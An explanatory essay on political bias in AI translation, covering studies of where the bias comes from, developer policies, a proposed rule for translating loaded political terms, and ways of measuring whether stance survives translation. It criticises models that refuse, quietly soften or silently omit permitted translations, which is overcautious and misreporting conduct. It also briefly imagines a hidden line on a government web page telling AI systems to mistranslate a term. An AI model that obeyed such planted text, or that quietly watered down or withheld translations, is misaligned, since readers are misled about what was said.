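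Some models' answers changed with the language of the scenario. Mistral, from France, favoured France only when the scenarios were in French. But in English it put just 9% of its probability on the two permitted answers, so its results in the two languages are hard to compare. Across the models, Bladon and Bent couldn't show that Chinese prompts strengthened the effect of post-training.

The test may also have missed preferences that the models had before post-training. At that stage a model has been trained to continue text, not to choose between answers, so post-training may have made an existing preference visible. The companies don't disclose enough for outsiders to know which part of post-training was responsible, or whether anyone intended the result. The test deliberately left out Taiwan, Xinjiang and other subjects on which Chinese developers face the strictest rules.

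### Which explanation fits translation?

Both explanations could be true. Waight and colleagues varied the documents and kept the post-training the same, while Bladon and Bent compared the same models before and after post-training. Each study could detect the cause it tested but could not show that the other was unimportant. The studies also measured different things, and neither measured translation.

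Lerner and Yvon did so in a later study, presented in the summer of 2026, and their evidence favours the training data. Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Sur l’équité politique des grands modèles de langue multilingues*, went back to the European Parliament speeches and calculated each model's perplexity, which measures how poorly it predicts a text. For a text of L tokens,

perplexity = 2^(−(1/L) × [log₂ P(t₁) + log₂ P(t₂ | t₁) + … + log₂ P(t_L | t₁, …, t_L₋₁)])

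A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. Before post-training, the largest Llama model had a perplexity of about 18 on speeches by the Socialists and Democrats and about 22 on speeches by non-attached members.

Parties whose words the model predicted badly before post-training also tended to get worse translations afterwards. When the model was given the source sentence, the correlation between perplexity and the Borda counts ranged from −0.57 to −0.95, depending on the model and the measure. Post-training changed the perplexities but hardly changed which parties did well. Lerner and Yvon conclude that the political bias comes from the initial training and that post-training has little effect on it.

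With only eight parties, a correlation has to reach about 0.74 to be statistically significant by the usual test, and several of these didn't. The liberals are an obvious exception, because the largest model predicted their speeches rather poorly but translated them well. Some parties may also use longer sentences or rarer words, which would make their speeches harder for any system, whatever its training data. Still, the researchers found a similar pattern in party manifestos in ten languages, where nationalist and far-right parties usually had the least predictable text and social democrats often had the most predictable.

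Together, the studies suggest that different forms of bias have different causes. Uneven translation quality probably comes mostly from the initial training, because a model handles familiar kinds of political language better. Refusals and deletions come mostly from developers. Either the initial training or developers could cause slanted word choice, such as ChatGPT-4's in Hebrew and English, and the available tests don't distinguish between the two. Developers can change a refusal policy fairly quickly, but a model's unfamiliarity with a party's language is harder to correct after the initial training.

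If models translate familiar text better, state media could help a government by making its official language more familiar to them. Chinese official prose is repeated so often on the web that models should predict it easily, and they may therefore translate a party communiqué more reliably than an essay by one of the party's critics. Researchers could check this by having one model translate official and dissident texts on the same subjects and asking bilingual readers to compare the translations with the originals.

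## Writing a rule of faithfulness for an AI translator

Even when a model handles a party's language poorly, its developers can set a goal for how it should translate loaded terms and publish that goal so that outsiders can hold them to it. Their choice becomes the default, which applies when users don't ask for anything in particular.

### Why a machine's default matters

Google Translate handles about a trillion words a month for more than a billion monthly users, according to company figures reported in *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden* (Colliander, 2026). A professional who translates 2,500 words a day for 20 days a month translates 50,000, so matching Google Translate's output would take 20 million full-time translators. Most of its words are presumably from menus, messages and product descriptions. But even if only one word in a million were a loaded term from an official text,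 it would still translate such terms a million times a month.

Human translators at least differ from one another. Scholars could measure how far the party's official English departed from the Chinese partly because Creemers had translated the same documents independently. A model applies the same habits to every document. People who rely on the same two or three models will therefore see the same wording everywhere, and may take that agreement as evidence that it is accurate.

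Few users can catch the mistakes. The translation scholar Binhua Wang (2025), in *A Survey-Based Analysis About Consequential Risk of Errors and Ethical Complexities*, describes a Chinese university's poster inviting new and old teachers and students to its canteen. ChatGPT divided the characters in the wrong places, so its translation invited new teachers to dine "before they pass away". Anyone can see that something has gone wrong there. Wang thinks the greater risk now comes from errors in fluent, coherent text, which people without training can't detect. "Military work" is one such error.

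Many of those people use the tools at work. Wang cites a 2024 survey of 2,520 British public service professionals. At least a third had used machine translation in their jobs, and 72% said workplace training had never mentioned it. Wang also searched Google in 2024 and again in 2025 for guidelines on using AI translation, and found almost none. But the search used a single English phrase, which would miss a good deal. Canada's government, for example, has published detailed rules.

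### What models treat as faithful

Translation scholars disagree about what translators owe, and to whom. *ETHICA-MT* (Asscher, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) turns several positions from that debate into a framework and a six-language benchmark of test cases in which the positions conflict. Current models mostly defaulted to what the researchers call "faithful representation" of the source text. Models varied in how well they followed instructions to apply a different ethic at the expense of the others.

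Asscher and Musolesi (2026), in *The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI*, name four of the priorities that can compete in translation: faithfulness to the source text, the needs of whoever ordered the translation, long-term cooperation between cultures, and drawing attention to cultural difference. A translator who cared most about cooperation might translate "dare to *douzheng*" in a way that wouldn't alarm foreigners, even if the result was less faithful to the Chinese.

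A default towards faithfulness helps readers of official texts, but Asscher and Musolesi point out that translators who agree on faithfulness must still choose which properties of the text to be faithful to. The version of the UN speech that lost its "passengers in the same boat" was faithful to the speaker's proposal but not to the reason given for it. Asscher and colleagues also stress that a model's ethical stance is hard for both people and software to judge. A developer who simply tells a model to "be faithful" may therefore get a smooth paraphrase, and evaluators may disagree about whether the model complied.

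### One model, two sets of duties

A general-purpose model translates, writes code, gives medical advice and answers questions about politics, and its developers train it to avoid harm and be fair in all these tasks. Asscher and Musolesi argue that this creates a conflict that specialised systems didn't have, because the same model follows both a profession's norms and a general morality.

In their account, a model picks up professional norms during its initial training, both from texts about translation, such as codes of ethics, and from translations. Post-training adds more norms, because the people who choose the examples and scoring criteria are also judging what good professional work looks like. The model's behavior then depends on its professional norms, its general ethics, the situation, and which set of norms takes priority when they clash.

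Asscher and Musolesi give the example of an inciting, misogynistic source text. A model that always puts general ethics first might soften the text or refuse to translate it, while one that always puts professional ethics first would translate it in full. They expect many models to settle somewhere between, and describe how using the philosopher John Rawls's idea of reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts principles and judgements about particular cases until they fit together.

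They combine this with Rawls's "lexical priority", under which an earlier principle must be fully satisfied before a later one counts, much as a dictionary orders words by their first letter before their second. The two ideas are hard to reconcile because strict priority leaves no room for compromise. Asscher and Musolesi also concede that training a model to balance several goals is only loosely like a person revising their principles. Their account is more useful for finding a model's limits than for explaining how the model reached them.

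To find those limits, they recommend testing a model on a series of slightly different cases. An AI legal adviser might keep a client's secret about a vague future threat but reveal one about an imminent threat. The point at which its response changes shows how it weighs confidentiality against preventing harm. A tester could do the same with a minister's speech, changing the word for opponents from "rivals" to "enemies" to "vermin", to see when the model begins to soften the language or refuse to translate it.

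According to Asscher and Musolesi, many professions hold that general ethics should take priority in such conflicts. Even on that view, a translator of official texts faces less conflict than their example suggests. General ethics includes honesty, and a translator who turns "vermin" into "opponents" deceives the reader about the minister. It also includes preventing harm, and the people the minister is threatening are safer if others know about the threat. So the general duty to be honest and the professional duty to be accurate usually lead to the same translation.

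### What developers' documents imply

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Model Spec as a formal framework for model behaviour. On 29 October 2026 the company reorganised it around five values, which *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The first is faithfulness to the people the model serves, whose instructions are ordinarily the best guide to what they want. This is closer to Vermeer's idea of purpose than to fidelity to a text. It supports giving a plain version to someone who asks for one, and honesty supports labelling it. If a user pastes in a communiqué and types only "translate", the model still has to infer what kind of translation the user wants.

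Earlier versions of OpenAI's Model Spec dealt more directly with text that a user supplies. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, they allowed models to transform some restricted material that users had provided, though never sexual content involving minors. Translation is a transformation, so those rules gave a model little reason to refuse to translate a political speech. They also gave "untrusted text" the lowest authority. If a government's web page contained a hidden line telling AI systems to translate *xuanchuan* as "publicity", the model should presumably not treat it as an instruction.

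One goal of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) was to protect the company from legal and reputational harm. This goal could conflict with faithful translation, since an exact translation of an ugly speech, shared as a screenshot, can embarrass the company whose model produced it.

Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Claude should by default prefer neutral terms to loaded ones on contested political subjects. This is sensible when Claude writes in its own voice, but a model that did the same in translation would turn "special military operation" into wording that neither Moscow nor Kyiv used. Other parts of the constitution suggest that Claude should translate closely. Its honesty rules cover what Claude sincerely asserts, and translating a false statement isn't asserting it. Claude should also be open about declining a task and shouldn't pass off a deliberately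 watered-down answer as its best work, and a translation that quietly weakens a threat looks very much like such an answer.

General principles like these are too broad to determine how a model should translate a set phrase. Carpuat and colleagues discuss a proposal to keep the ethics of machine translation partly separate from general AI ethics, so that it can address the details of translation. A rule for loaded terms would do this on a small scale, and the translator would still have to follow the developer's other rules.

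### What institutions require

Canada's federal government, which works in English and French, has some of the most specific rules. Its Translation Bureau built an AI tool called GCtranslate and trained it only on Canadian material that its own translators had translated. The Bureau's slide presentation *GCtranslate* reports an average of 800 users and a million words a day after the tool launched in one department in June 2025.

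Under the Government of Canada's *Policy Implementation Notice for Departmental Adoption of GCtranslate* (May 2026), institutions should use the tool by default for routine internal translation. A professional translator must review the translation of "high-impact" texts, such as those for the public or for ministers. In its slides, the Bureau lists laws, Cabinet memoranda, speeches and news releases among the documents in which errors could have serious consequences, and recommends AI for informal emails, meeting invitations, minutes and personal notes. Nearly every kind of official text likely to contain a loaded term therefore goes to a professional.

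For texts that aren't on either list, the Translation Bureau's *Using artificial intelligence for translation purposes* suggests asking whether an error could damage a reputation, misinform someone, lead to a complaint or legal action, endanger health or safety, or violate someone's language rights. One "yes" is enough to bring in a professional. These questions suit loaded terms, which often look easy to translate, because they are about the consequences of an error rather than the difficulty of the language.

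MobileSyrup's *The government's AI translation tool keeps making mistakes* (2026) reported that GCtranslate, the Canadian government's tool, made a large number of errors in its first six months. The examples of bad translation in the Bureau's slides, which aren't attributed to GCtranslate, are obvious. The Logic's *Ottawa rushes to build its own AI translator* describes a security sign that told French speakers to put their keys and phones in the garbage, because someone had translated "bin" as *poubelle*. A translation that softens a minister's promise gives readers no such obvious reason to question it.

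The Bureau also plans to shrink by 339 employees over five years as staff retire or leave, according to The Canadian Press's *Union calls out Carney government over cuts to translation bureau* (2026). The employees' union objects that over 90% of federal translations are from English into French, so francophones will suffer if quality falls. The official languages commissioner, Kelly Burke, accepts that AI can be useful but says a qualified professional must be involved. For now, a translator's advice or revision typically takes one business day, according to Parks Canada's *Discover GCtranslate* (2026). A rule that depends on human review will work less well if use of the tool grows while the number of reviewers falls.

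The European Commission runs its own machine translation service, eTranslation. The European Union's institutions also maintain a term database called IATE, and the United Nations has one called UNTERM. These databases help translators keep names and technical terms consistent across languages. Institutions sometimes use names to avoid taking sides. For example, UN documents in English use "Falkland Islands (Malvinas)", while those in Spanish put *Malvinas* first and the English name in brackets.

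All of these institutions mostly translate their own documents, so they know what they meant, can change a sentence that won't translate, and can choose names for themselves. Someone in Ottawa reading a Chinese communiqué has none of those advantages. Rules about when to call in a professional also don't specify what either the professional or the machine should write.

### A candidate rule

The following is a candidate rule for official texts and quotations from them. No developer has adopted it in this form.

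1. When the text quotes a document that has an authentic version in the target language, use that version.
2. Translate a loaded term at its original strength, and keep the same translation when the same term recurs in the same sense.
3. Leave open whatever the source text leaves open.
4. Explain in a translator's note, and keep the explanation out of the translated sentence.
5. If the user wants a plain-language version, provide it and label it as one.
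6. Tell the user about anything you omit or refuse to translate.

The rule applies only to loaded terms, which the translator still identifies with the neutral paraphrase test. The rest of the translation can be as natural as the target language allows, so the boat and the sword can still become an ordinary English phrase.

"Original strength" means how harsh or warm the wording is for its original readers, as far as the translator can tell. When the translator can't tell, the safest choice is usually the closest literal wording and a note about the doubt. Recurring terms need the same translation each time so that readers can see when the official wording changes.

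When these instructions conflict, the wording of an authentic version takes priority over the translator's judgment of how strong a term is, so a quotation from the 1979 communiqué keeps "acknowledges" even though *chengren* can be stronger. Keeping an ambiguity also takes priority over matching a term's strength, because a translator who settles a disputed clause changes what the parties agreed to. That is a more serious error than using a slightly mild verb, which misrepresents how strongly a government feels.

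Notes need limits too, or they will turn into commentary. Two sentences are usually enough to say what kind of term it is, who uses it, and what the official rendering is if it differs from the translator's. The translator shouldn't guess at motives in a note, but it can report a dispute about what a term means if it names the sides.

No list will cover every case. A post about teaching ethics to translators, published on a European Commission website, says that professional codes can encourage good decisions but can't anticipate every situation. Developers should therefore give the model the reason for the rule as well as the rule. The reason is that readers who can't check a translation should still be able to find out what the government said and how it chose to say it.

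### The rule applied to three texts

The first example comes from the party's communiqué of October 2026. The second is a standard Chinese government claim about islands that Japan controls. The third is an invented French sentence about Resolution 1441, which the Security Council adopted in November 2002, a few months before the invasion of Iraq.

| Source text | Translation | Translator's note |
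|---|---|---|
| 将反腐败斗争进行到底 | "carry the struggle against corruption through to the end" | "Struggle" (*douzheng*) is a standard party term. Mao used it for class struggle, and the party now uses it for many kinds of effort. Official English: "carrying this fight through to the end". |
| 钓鱼岛及其附属岛屿是中国的固有领土 | "Diaoyu Dao and its affiliated islands are China's inherent territory." | Japan administers these islands and calls them the Senkaku Islands. China, Japan and Taiwan all claim them. |
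| *La résolution 1441 promet à l'Iraq de « graves conséquences ».* | "Resolution 1441 promises Iraq 'serious consequences'." | The quoted words follow the Council's English text. Its members disagreed about whether they authorised force. |

The note on *douzheng* leaves out the 1977 headline that ended with the same words, because nobody has shown that the 2026 drafters meant to recall it. A historian might want to know about the headline, and the model could mention it as a possible allusion if asked. If "military *douzheng*" appeared later in the same text, the model would translate it as "military struggle", and the reader would already know from the earlier note not to assume that anyone was fighting.

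In February 2025, the Japanese broadcaster NHK used Google's translation system to produce online Chinese subtitles for an English-language news report on talks between Japan and the United States. According to the AI Incident Database, the report called a disputed group of islands the Senkakus, but the subtitles called them the "Diaoyu Islands in Okinawa Prefecture". The phrase combined China's name for the islands with Japan's claim that they belong to one of its prefectures, so neither government would use it. An employee noticed the error, and NHK shut down the whole subtitle service, which covered nine languages.

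When a place's name is part of a dispute, replacing it changes which side the speaker appears to take. Google's system used the name Diaoyu, which is understandable because Chinese speakers normally call the islands that. English speakers likewise say "Germany" for *Deutschland*, but nobody's claim to Germany depends on the name. The subtitles could have kept the Japanese name, which can be written in Chinese as 尖阁诸岛. A longer text could add the Chinese name in a note.

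In translating Resolution 1441, a model might replace "serious consequences" with "military action", which is what many people thought the phrase meant. China, France and Russia declared on the day of the vote that the text gave no automatic authority to use force. The United States agreed that there was no automatic trigger but maintained that the resolution didn't prevent any country from acting. The vague phrase allowed all four to vote for it. The translation also keeps the speaker's "promises", even though the Council's English text has "warned", because the word is the speaker's own and isn't part of the quotation.

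These outputs, especially the first, would be less useful without the notes, but they would still be accurate. This matters because many readers will see a copy of the translation without the notes.

### Glossaries, settings and parallel versions

A fixed glossary would be simpler. The developer lists important terms with their approved translations, and the model looks them up. A glossary makes translations consistent, lets outsiders inspect the choices in advance, and suits an institution that publishes the same text in several languages. For instance, GCtranslate uses the Canadian government's own terminology, and users don't expect it to find independent names for Canadian programmes.

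When an AI translates another government's texts, whoever compiles the glossary has a great deal of power over the wording. A developer who adopted the party's list would get "Publicity Department" every time, while one who used the Pentagon's would get "hide and bide". A glossary also works badly for words such as *xuanchuan* that need different translations in different contexts, and it can't contain a slogan that appeared this morning. If the software accepts near matches, it might give the old translation for an altered formula, and readers would miss the change they were looking for. A glossary therefore works better as one source the model consults under the rule, particularly for authentic texts and official renderings.

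Another option is to let users choose a mode, such as "close", "plain" or "for a general audience". *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026) proposes a way to prompt models to adapt translations to an audience and intent, and a way to evaluate the results. Offering modes fits the purpose-based theories well, and a firm's manager and a historian could each get what they need. The paper acknowledges that people could use such instructions to change a text's register for impersonation or persuasion, although the same risk applies to any system that lets users control style.

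A translator that offers modes still needs a default. Many users won't open the settings, and those who don't know that *douzheng* has a history have no reason to. A mode also affects people who never chose it, since a newspaper might print a "plain" version as though it were a quotation. The candidate rule lets the user choose a mode but requires the label to stay with the translation.

A model could instead always give two parallel versions, one close and one plain. For the communiqué these would be "carry the struggle against corruption through to the end" and "keep acting against corruption until the job is done". For a sentence or two this is probably better than a note, because even readers with no interest in terminology would see at once how much depends on the wording. But two versions of a congress report would be twice as long, few people would compare them, and anyone with a point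 to make could quote whichever suited them. Neither version would explain that "struggle" is a stock term. Parallel versions are most useful on request, or for the most disputed phrase in a document.

### Are notes political too?

Choosing which terms get a note and what it contains can favour one side. A model that explained every Chinese slogan and no American ones would make China's language look strange and America's look normal, even if each note was true. Baker's argument about framing applies to the notes as much as to the translation.

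Since 2012, for example, EU documents have often included an asterisk after "Kosovo", which declared independence from Serbia in 2008. The footnote says that the name is "without prejudice to positions on status" and cites a Security Council resolution that Serbia relies on and a court opinion that Kosovo relies on. Serbian and Kosovar negotiators agreed on the wording in EU-mediated talks. Since they needed to negotiate it, they clearly didn't think of the note as neutral background information.

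Notes are political, but readers can see them and disagree with them. If a translator changes "struggle" to "efforts", the reader doesn't know there is anything to disagree with. This is the main reason to put explanations in notes rather than in the translated sentence, and it applies even when the explanation is bad.

Developers can also make the selection fairer by applying the same test to every government. "Rules-based international order" is a stock phrase of the United States and its allies, and Chinese and Russian officials have long objected to it. A model should explain that phrase when translating an American statement into Chinese if it would explain "a community with a shared future for mankind" when translating a Chinese statement into English.

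Developers could stop notes from varying with the reader's language by writing one note for each common term, having people from several countries check it, publishing it, and translating it for everyone. The model would then only need to write notes for new phrases. Governments would certainly complain about some entries, but others could read and judge the published text, which is better than arguing about a single chatbot's answer.

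### Do notes clutter the page?

One note at the first use of *douzheng* in the 2022 congress report covers the later uses, and a note at every use would be unbearable to read. On a screen, the note can stay hidden until the reader taps the word. The translator can omit the notes if a reader asks, provided that the translation mentions that they are available.

Headlines, subtitles and speech are harder because they leave no room to explain a term. A headline can use quotation marks and attribution to show that the wording is the source's, as in "Party vows to continue 'struggle' against corruption". A subtitle has room only for a close translation. In both cases a slightly puzzling word is better than a comfortable one, because a puzzled reader can look the word up. Some people will still be misled, and a rule can't prevent that in these media.

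Readers also skip notes. If only one in ten opens them, the other nine depend entirely on the translated sentence, so it should be right on its own. A note can't excuse a misleading translation.

### Propaganda and refusal

The candidate rule doesn't stop a government from using faithful translations to spread propaganda. A government that once had to pay translators can now use a model to publish a speech in fifty languages the same day, and it will delete any translator's notes first. But governments with ambitions abroad already have translators, and many can run an open model on their own computers. If a developer responded by making its model soften official texts or refuse to translate them, it would cause such a government some inconvenience and deprive everyone else of a reliable way to find out what that government was telling people.

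Repetition is a more serious worry, because a note on "special military operation" will help less the tenth time than the first. Journalists and others who write in their own voice can do the most about this, by quoting the phrase once and using "war" in the rest of the article.

Readers may need a faithful translation even when a text encourages violence, which is the strongest case for refusal. In 1998 the International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda convicted Jean-Paul Akayesu, a former mayor, of genocide and of inciting others to commit it. The judges relied on Mathias Ruzindana, a linguist, to explain loaded terms that people had used in Kinyarwanda in 1994, such as *inyenzi*. The word literally means "cockroach", and extremists used it for Tutsi. The judges needed both the word and an explanation of how people had used it. A translator who refused to repeat it, or who wrote "enemy" to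 avoid giving offence, would have made the crime harder to understand.

Like courts, journalists, aid workers and the people under threat have good reasons to ask for a translation of the same speech, and they often need it while there is still time to act. The ugliness of a text is therefore a poor reason to refuse, but the user's evident purpose can be a better one. If someone asks a model to translate a call to attack a particular family into the language of the people gathering outside the family's house, the translation is part of the attack, and the model should refuse. Asscher and Musolesi quote the ethicist Benjamin Freedman on a similar exception in medicine, where a doctor's duty to protect others can override confidentiality if a patient poses a serious threat to someone.

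Most requests don't reveal why the user wants a translation, so a model's inferences about purpose will sometimes be wrong. Wrongly refusing to translate an official text does a lot of harm, and refusing usually does little good, since the government has already published the text to the people it wanted to reach. An AI translator should translate official texts unless the request itself gives strong evidence that the user means to take part in violence.

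If a user asks for a slanted translation, such as Xi's speech "as a fascist would translate it", the model can decline or produce an adaptation, but it shouldn't call the result a translation of the speech. Human translators may turn down work they find objectionable, as Newmark recommended, and their clients can usually find someone else. A refusal by a widely used model affects far more people at once, including some who have no other translator.

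Some developers will have to refuse to translate some passages because of the law where they operate, but they should still disclose the omission. DeepSeek's message that a Taiwanese poem was beyond its current scope showed the user that something was missing, but it explained the reason poorly. A better message would be "I have translated the first three paragraphs. I can't translate the fourth because of legal restrictions on this service." If the law also forbids giving the reason, the model can still mark where text is missing so that the reader can take the fourth paragraph to another translator.

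## Measuring whether political meaning survives translation

A developer that adopts a rule for loaded terms still has to check whether its model follows the rule across thousands of sentences and many languages. The standard methods for scoring translations are good at catching nonsense, but most would not flag "military work" because it makes sense and is acceptable English.

### BLEU and the softened reference

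In 2002 Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU*, proposed a cheap substitute for human judges that researchers still use widely. It rests on the idea that a machine translation is better the closer it comes to a professional human one. A program works out what share of the machine's words also appear in the reference translation, then does the same for runs of two, three and four words. It combines the four shares, p₁ to p₄, like this:

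BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP is a penalty for translations shorter than the reference and otherwise equals 1. A translation identical to the reference scores 1.

The Chinese government's 2023 work report contains the clause 党的二十大胜利召开, literally "the party's twentieth congress victoriously convened". The official English replaces "victoriously" with "successfully", a word a company might use about its annual meeting. With the official English as the reference, four possible translations get these scores.

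| Translation | p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄ | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| "The Party successfully convened its 20th National Congress" | 8/8, 7/7, 6/6, 5/5 | 1.00 |
| "The Party victoriously convened its 20th National Congress" | 7/8, 5/7, 3/6, 2/5 | 0.59 |
| "The Party unsuccessfully convened its 20th National Congress" | 7/8, 5/7, 3/6, 2/5 | 0.59 |
| "The Party successfully held its 20th National Congress" | 7/8, 5/7, 3/6, 1/5 | 0.50 |

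The faithful translation loses two-fifths of its score for keeping "victoriously", and a translation that reverses the meaning gets the same score. Changing "convened" to "held" hardly matters, but it lowers the score more than either of these does, because the word is nearer the middle of the sentence and replacing it breaks up more four-word runs.

Scoring a longer document with BLEU won't remove the advantage of a system that softens the Chinese in the same way as the party's official English. Papineni and colleagues only meant BLEU to match human judgement over a whole collection of texts, where they expected differences of style between translators to cancel out. They thought one reference per sentence might be enough if the references didn't all come from the same translator. The party's official English comes close to failing that condition, because its translators share an established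 wording that is often gentler than the Chinese.

The first example in the 2002 paper is a Chinese sentence about the army and the party. In the better of its two candidate translations, the military "always obeys the commands of the party". Of that translation's 18 words, only "obeys" does not appear in any of the three human reference translations.

Adding more reference translations does not necessarily make automatic scores more reliable. In *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020) found that ordinary references favour output written in their own style, and that using several references did not improve BLEU's agreement with human judges on high-quality translations. Agreement improved when linguists paraphrased a reference as much as possible. But the paraphrasing instructions recommended using as many synonyms as possible, which would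 ruin a test of set phrases. For official texts, a tester would do better to commission references from independent translators and ask them not to soften loaded terms.

Zhang, Beard and colleagues (2026), in *Automated evaluation of LLMs for effective machine translation of Mandarin Chinese*, compared machine translations of articles from Global Times, a party-owned newspaper, with the newspaper's own English versions. They treated the English versions as expert translations and concluded that language models do well on news. But wherever the newspaper had softened the Chinese in its English version, a model would have scored better by softening it too.

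### COMET and similarity of meaning

*COMET* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) scores translations with a trained model instead of counting words. A multilingual language model turns the source text, the machine translation and the reference into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that tend to be similar when meanings are similar. Another network, trained on human scores, compares the embeddings and predicts the score a human would give. COMET can therefore accept "held" for "convened". It also compares the translation with the source, so "victoriously" might get some credit for matching the Chinese.

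The reference still matters most in this design. Rei and colleagues fed the reference's embedding directly into the network but used the source's only in comparisons with the translation. Adding the source embedding directly had helped in just 8 of 18 language pairs, by an average of 0.0009 in those pairs. The human judgements behind the original versions came from technical and life-science sentences, news, and 12,000 customer-support messages. People who rate a support chat have little reason to consider whether a word recalls Mao, so a model trained to predict their scores won't learn to take it into account.

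Some evidence suggests that trained measures handle poor references better than BLEU does. *Trained MT Metrics Learn to Cope with Machine-translated References* (2023) cites a finding that references made by correcting machine output seemed to inflate BLEU scores but not COMET scores. Those references were suspect because they read like machine translation. An official reference translation that softens political terms reads like good English, so COMET may have no way to detect the problem.

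Researchers also compare embeddings directly, usually with cosine similarity, which is close to 1 when two texts have nearly the same embedding. In Skórski's study of social media posts, the English and Polish versions averaged 0.889, above the study's 0.80 threshold for strong equivalence. A manual review still found slang whose translation was grammatically correct but changed the tone. *Targum* (2026), a collection of New Testament translations in several languages, reports that most pairs of translations in the same language score above 0.8, and warns that the measure can miss small changes in the text, which would include an adverb added to a set phrase.

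### Marking errors by hand

Human evaluation can be much more precise. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a professional translator reads the source and the translation, highlights each error, and gives it a category and a severity. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) gave most major errors 5 points, most minor errors 1 and matters of taste 0, so a lower total is better. Raters saw the whole document, which helps with recurring terms.

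The categories include mistranslation, omission, grammar, inappropriate terminology and awkward style, but none covers connotation or allusion. A rater who noticed "successfully convened" could mark it as a major mistranslation (5 penalty points), a minor terminology problem (1 point) or a matter of taste (0 points). The same rater might mark "victoriously convened" as awkward, which adds 1 point. The softened version could then score better, with 0 penalty points against 1, even with no reference translation involved.

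Freitag and colleagues tested Chinese-to-English translation mostly on sentences from Chinese government news pages, so their results are directly relevant to official prose. Professional raters found it hard to agree, with the most lenient giving an average of 3.50 penalty points per segment and the strictest 6.27. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that agreement between pairs of raters was about 0.41 for Chinese to English, compared with 0.58 for English to German.

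The professionals did agree that human translations were better than machine ones. Crowd workers, who compared the same English translations with a reference translation instead of the Chinese original, had ranked a professional human translation last of nine. An ordinary reader of a translated communiqué also judges it without reading the original, and has no reference translation either.

MQM allows testers to add categories, so they could add "charge weakened", "charge strengthened", "allusion lost" and "ambiguity resolved". They could score these separately from correctness, as annotators did with bias for *Do Multilingual Large Language Models Mitigate Stereotype Bias?* (2024). The annotators first judged whether a translated test sentence was correct, then whether it carried more, less or the same bias as the English. A rater could likewise mark "successfully convened" as correct but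 weaker, which seems right.

### Standards made for political texts

In *A BLEU-Based Evaluation of ChatGPT's Chinese-to-English Translation*, He and Ghassemiazghandi tested ChatGPT on the 2023 work report. Its three translations scored between 0.31 and 0.37 on BLEU against the official English. Three experienced translators then marked them out of 6, and the averages were 5.53 for fluency, 5.22 for grammar and 4.43 for cultural and ideological accuracy. He and Ghassemiazghandi conclude that BLEU alone is not enough to evaluate translations of political texts.

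He and Ghassemiazghandi are right, but their results support their claim less strongly than they appear to. BLEU and the human judges ranked the three translations in the same order. A BLEU score of 0.31 isn't a sign of a bad translation, since one of the human translators in the original BLEU paper scored 0.26 against two references and 0.35 against four. He and Ghassemiazghandi selected 100 passages, but their examples all come from the opening paragraph. Nearly all the human scores are in thirds of a point, such as 4.67 and 5.33, which would result from three people each giving a whole translation a single whole-number score and averaging the three. The study also reports no statistics on how closely the three judges agreed.

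They also judge ideological accuracy partly by the official English translation. They fault ChatGPT for writing "the party" where the official version has "the Communist Party of China (CPC)", and "epidemic" or "pandemic" where it has "Covid-19". The official choices are clearer to foreign readers, but ChatGPT's are closer to the Chinese. They don't discuss "successfully convened", which appears in the same paragraph. Human judges can evidently depend on a softened reference translation as much as a program does.

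*Standards for Assessing the Quality of Political Discourse Translation* (Liu, 2025) proposes a more elaborate, three-level scheme for Chinese-to-Russian translation, built on informational integrity, linguistic accuracy and intercultural readability. It divides these into 10 parameters and then into 36 more detailed ones, and uses language models to help diagnose problems. Such a long checklist should make evaluators look at aspects of a translation that a single score would hide.

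The scheme also adapts Chinese standards for translating the country's political discourse, so it may be better at checking whether a translation suits the text's issuer than whether it tells foreign readers what officials at home were told. If the results were added up with all 36 parameters counting equally, a translation that failed completely on connotation would lose less than 3% of its marks, and a gain in readability could make up for the loss.

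### Testing whether stance stays the same

Shafiabadi and Yvon (2026), in *Biases in Translation*, measure something closer to political meaning. They treat the preservation of stance as an invariance, a property that should stay the same when something else changes. If a sentence criticises a policy in Chinese, its English translation should criticise the policy too. In symbols, for a source text x and its translation T(x):

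stance(T(x)) = stance(x)

A tester can label the stance of each source sentence and of its translation, then look for a pattern in the changes. Shafiabadi and Yvon adapted two classical statistical tests for this purpose, McNemar's test and the two-proportion Z-test. This method needs no reference translation, so a softened reference can't distort the result.

The following figures are invented. A tester has 500 sentences, 200 of them critical and 300 neutral, and a system translates them all.

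| | Critical in translation | Neutral in translation |
|---|---|---|
| Critical in source | 160 | 40 |
| Neutral in source | 15 | 285 |

McNemar's test ignores the 445 sentences that kept their stance and compares the two kinds of change:

(40 − 15)² / (40 + 15) = 625 / 55 ≈ 11.4

If the system had no tendency either way, a sentence that changed would be equally likely to become critical or neutral, and the result would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. A result of 11.4 would occur less than once in a thousand tests, so the shift towards neutral is systematic.

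If 40 sentences change in each direction, the result is (40 − 40)² / 80 = 0, although 80 sentences have changed stance, compared with 55 before. The test detects whether the changes lean in one direction, but not how many there are. A journalist who quotes one of those 80 sentences will misrepresent its stance, whatever happened to the others, so testers should also report the share of sentences that changed, which is 11% in the first case and 16% in the second.

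The two-proportion Z-test compares the overall share of critical sentences, which in the first example fell from 40% to 35%. In its textbook form, it divides the difference by the amount of variation expected from chance:

z = (0.40 − 0.35) / √(0.375 × 0.625 × (1/500 + 1/500)) ≈ 1.63

That is below the usual threshold of 1.96, so this test does not detect the shift that McNemar's test detected. The textbook version treats the originals and the translations as two unrelated groups, so it ignores which translation belongs to which source sentence. It is more useful when the groups are separate, as when a tester compares the share of softened sentences in speeches by two governments.

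To check their method, Shafiabadi and Yvon ran it on translations with deliberately distorted stances. The tests detected different degrees of distortion. The researchers then evaluated twelve multilingual models, and none reliably preserved stance in every language direction tested.

That is a demanding standard, and a model could fail it despite doing well in most translation directions. It could also fail by chance. If a tester tried 20 independent directions at a 5% significance threshold without correcting for the number of tests, a flawless system would fail at least one about 64% of the time. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a model that preserves stance from French into English will also preserve it from English into French.

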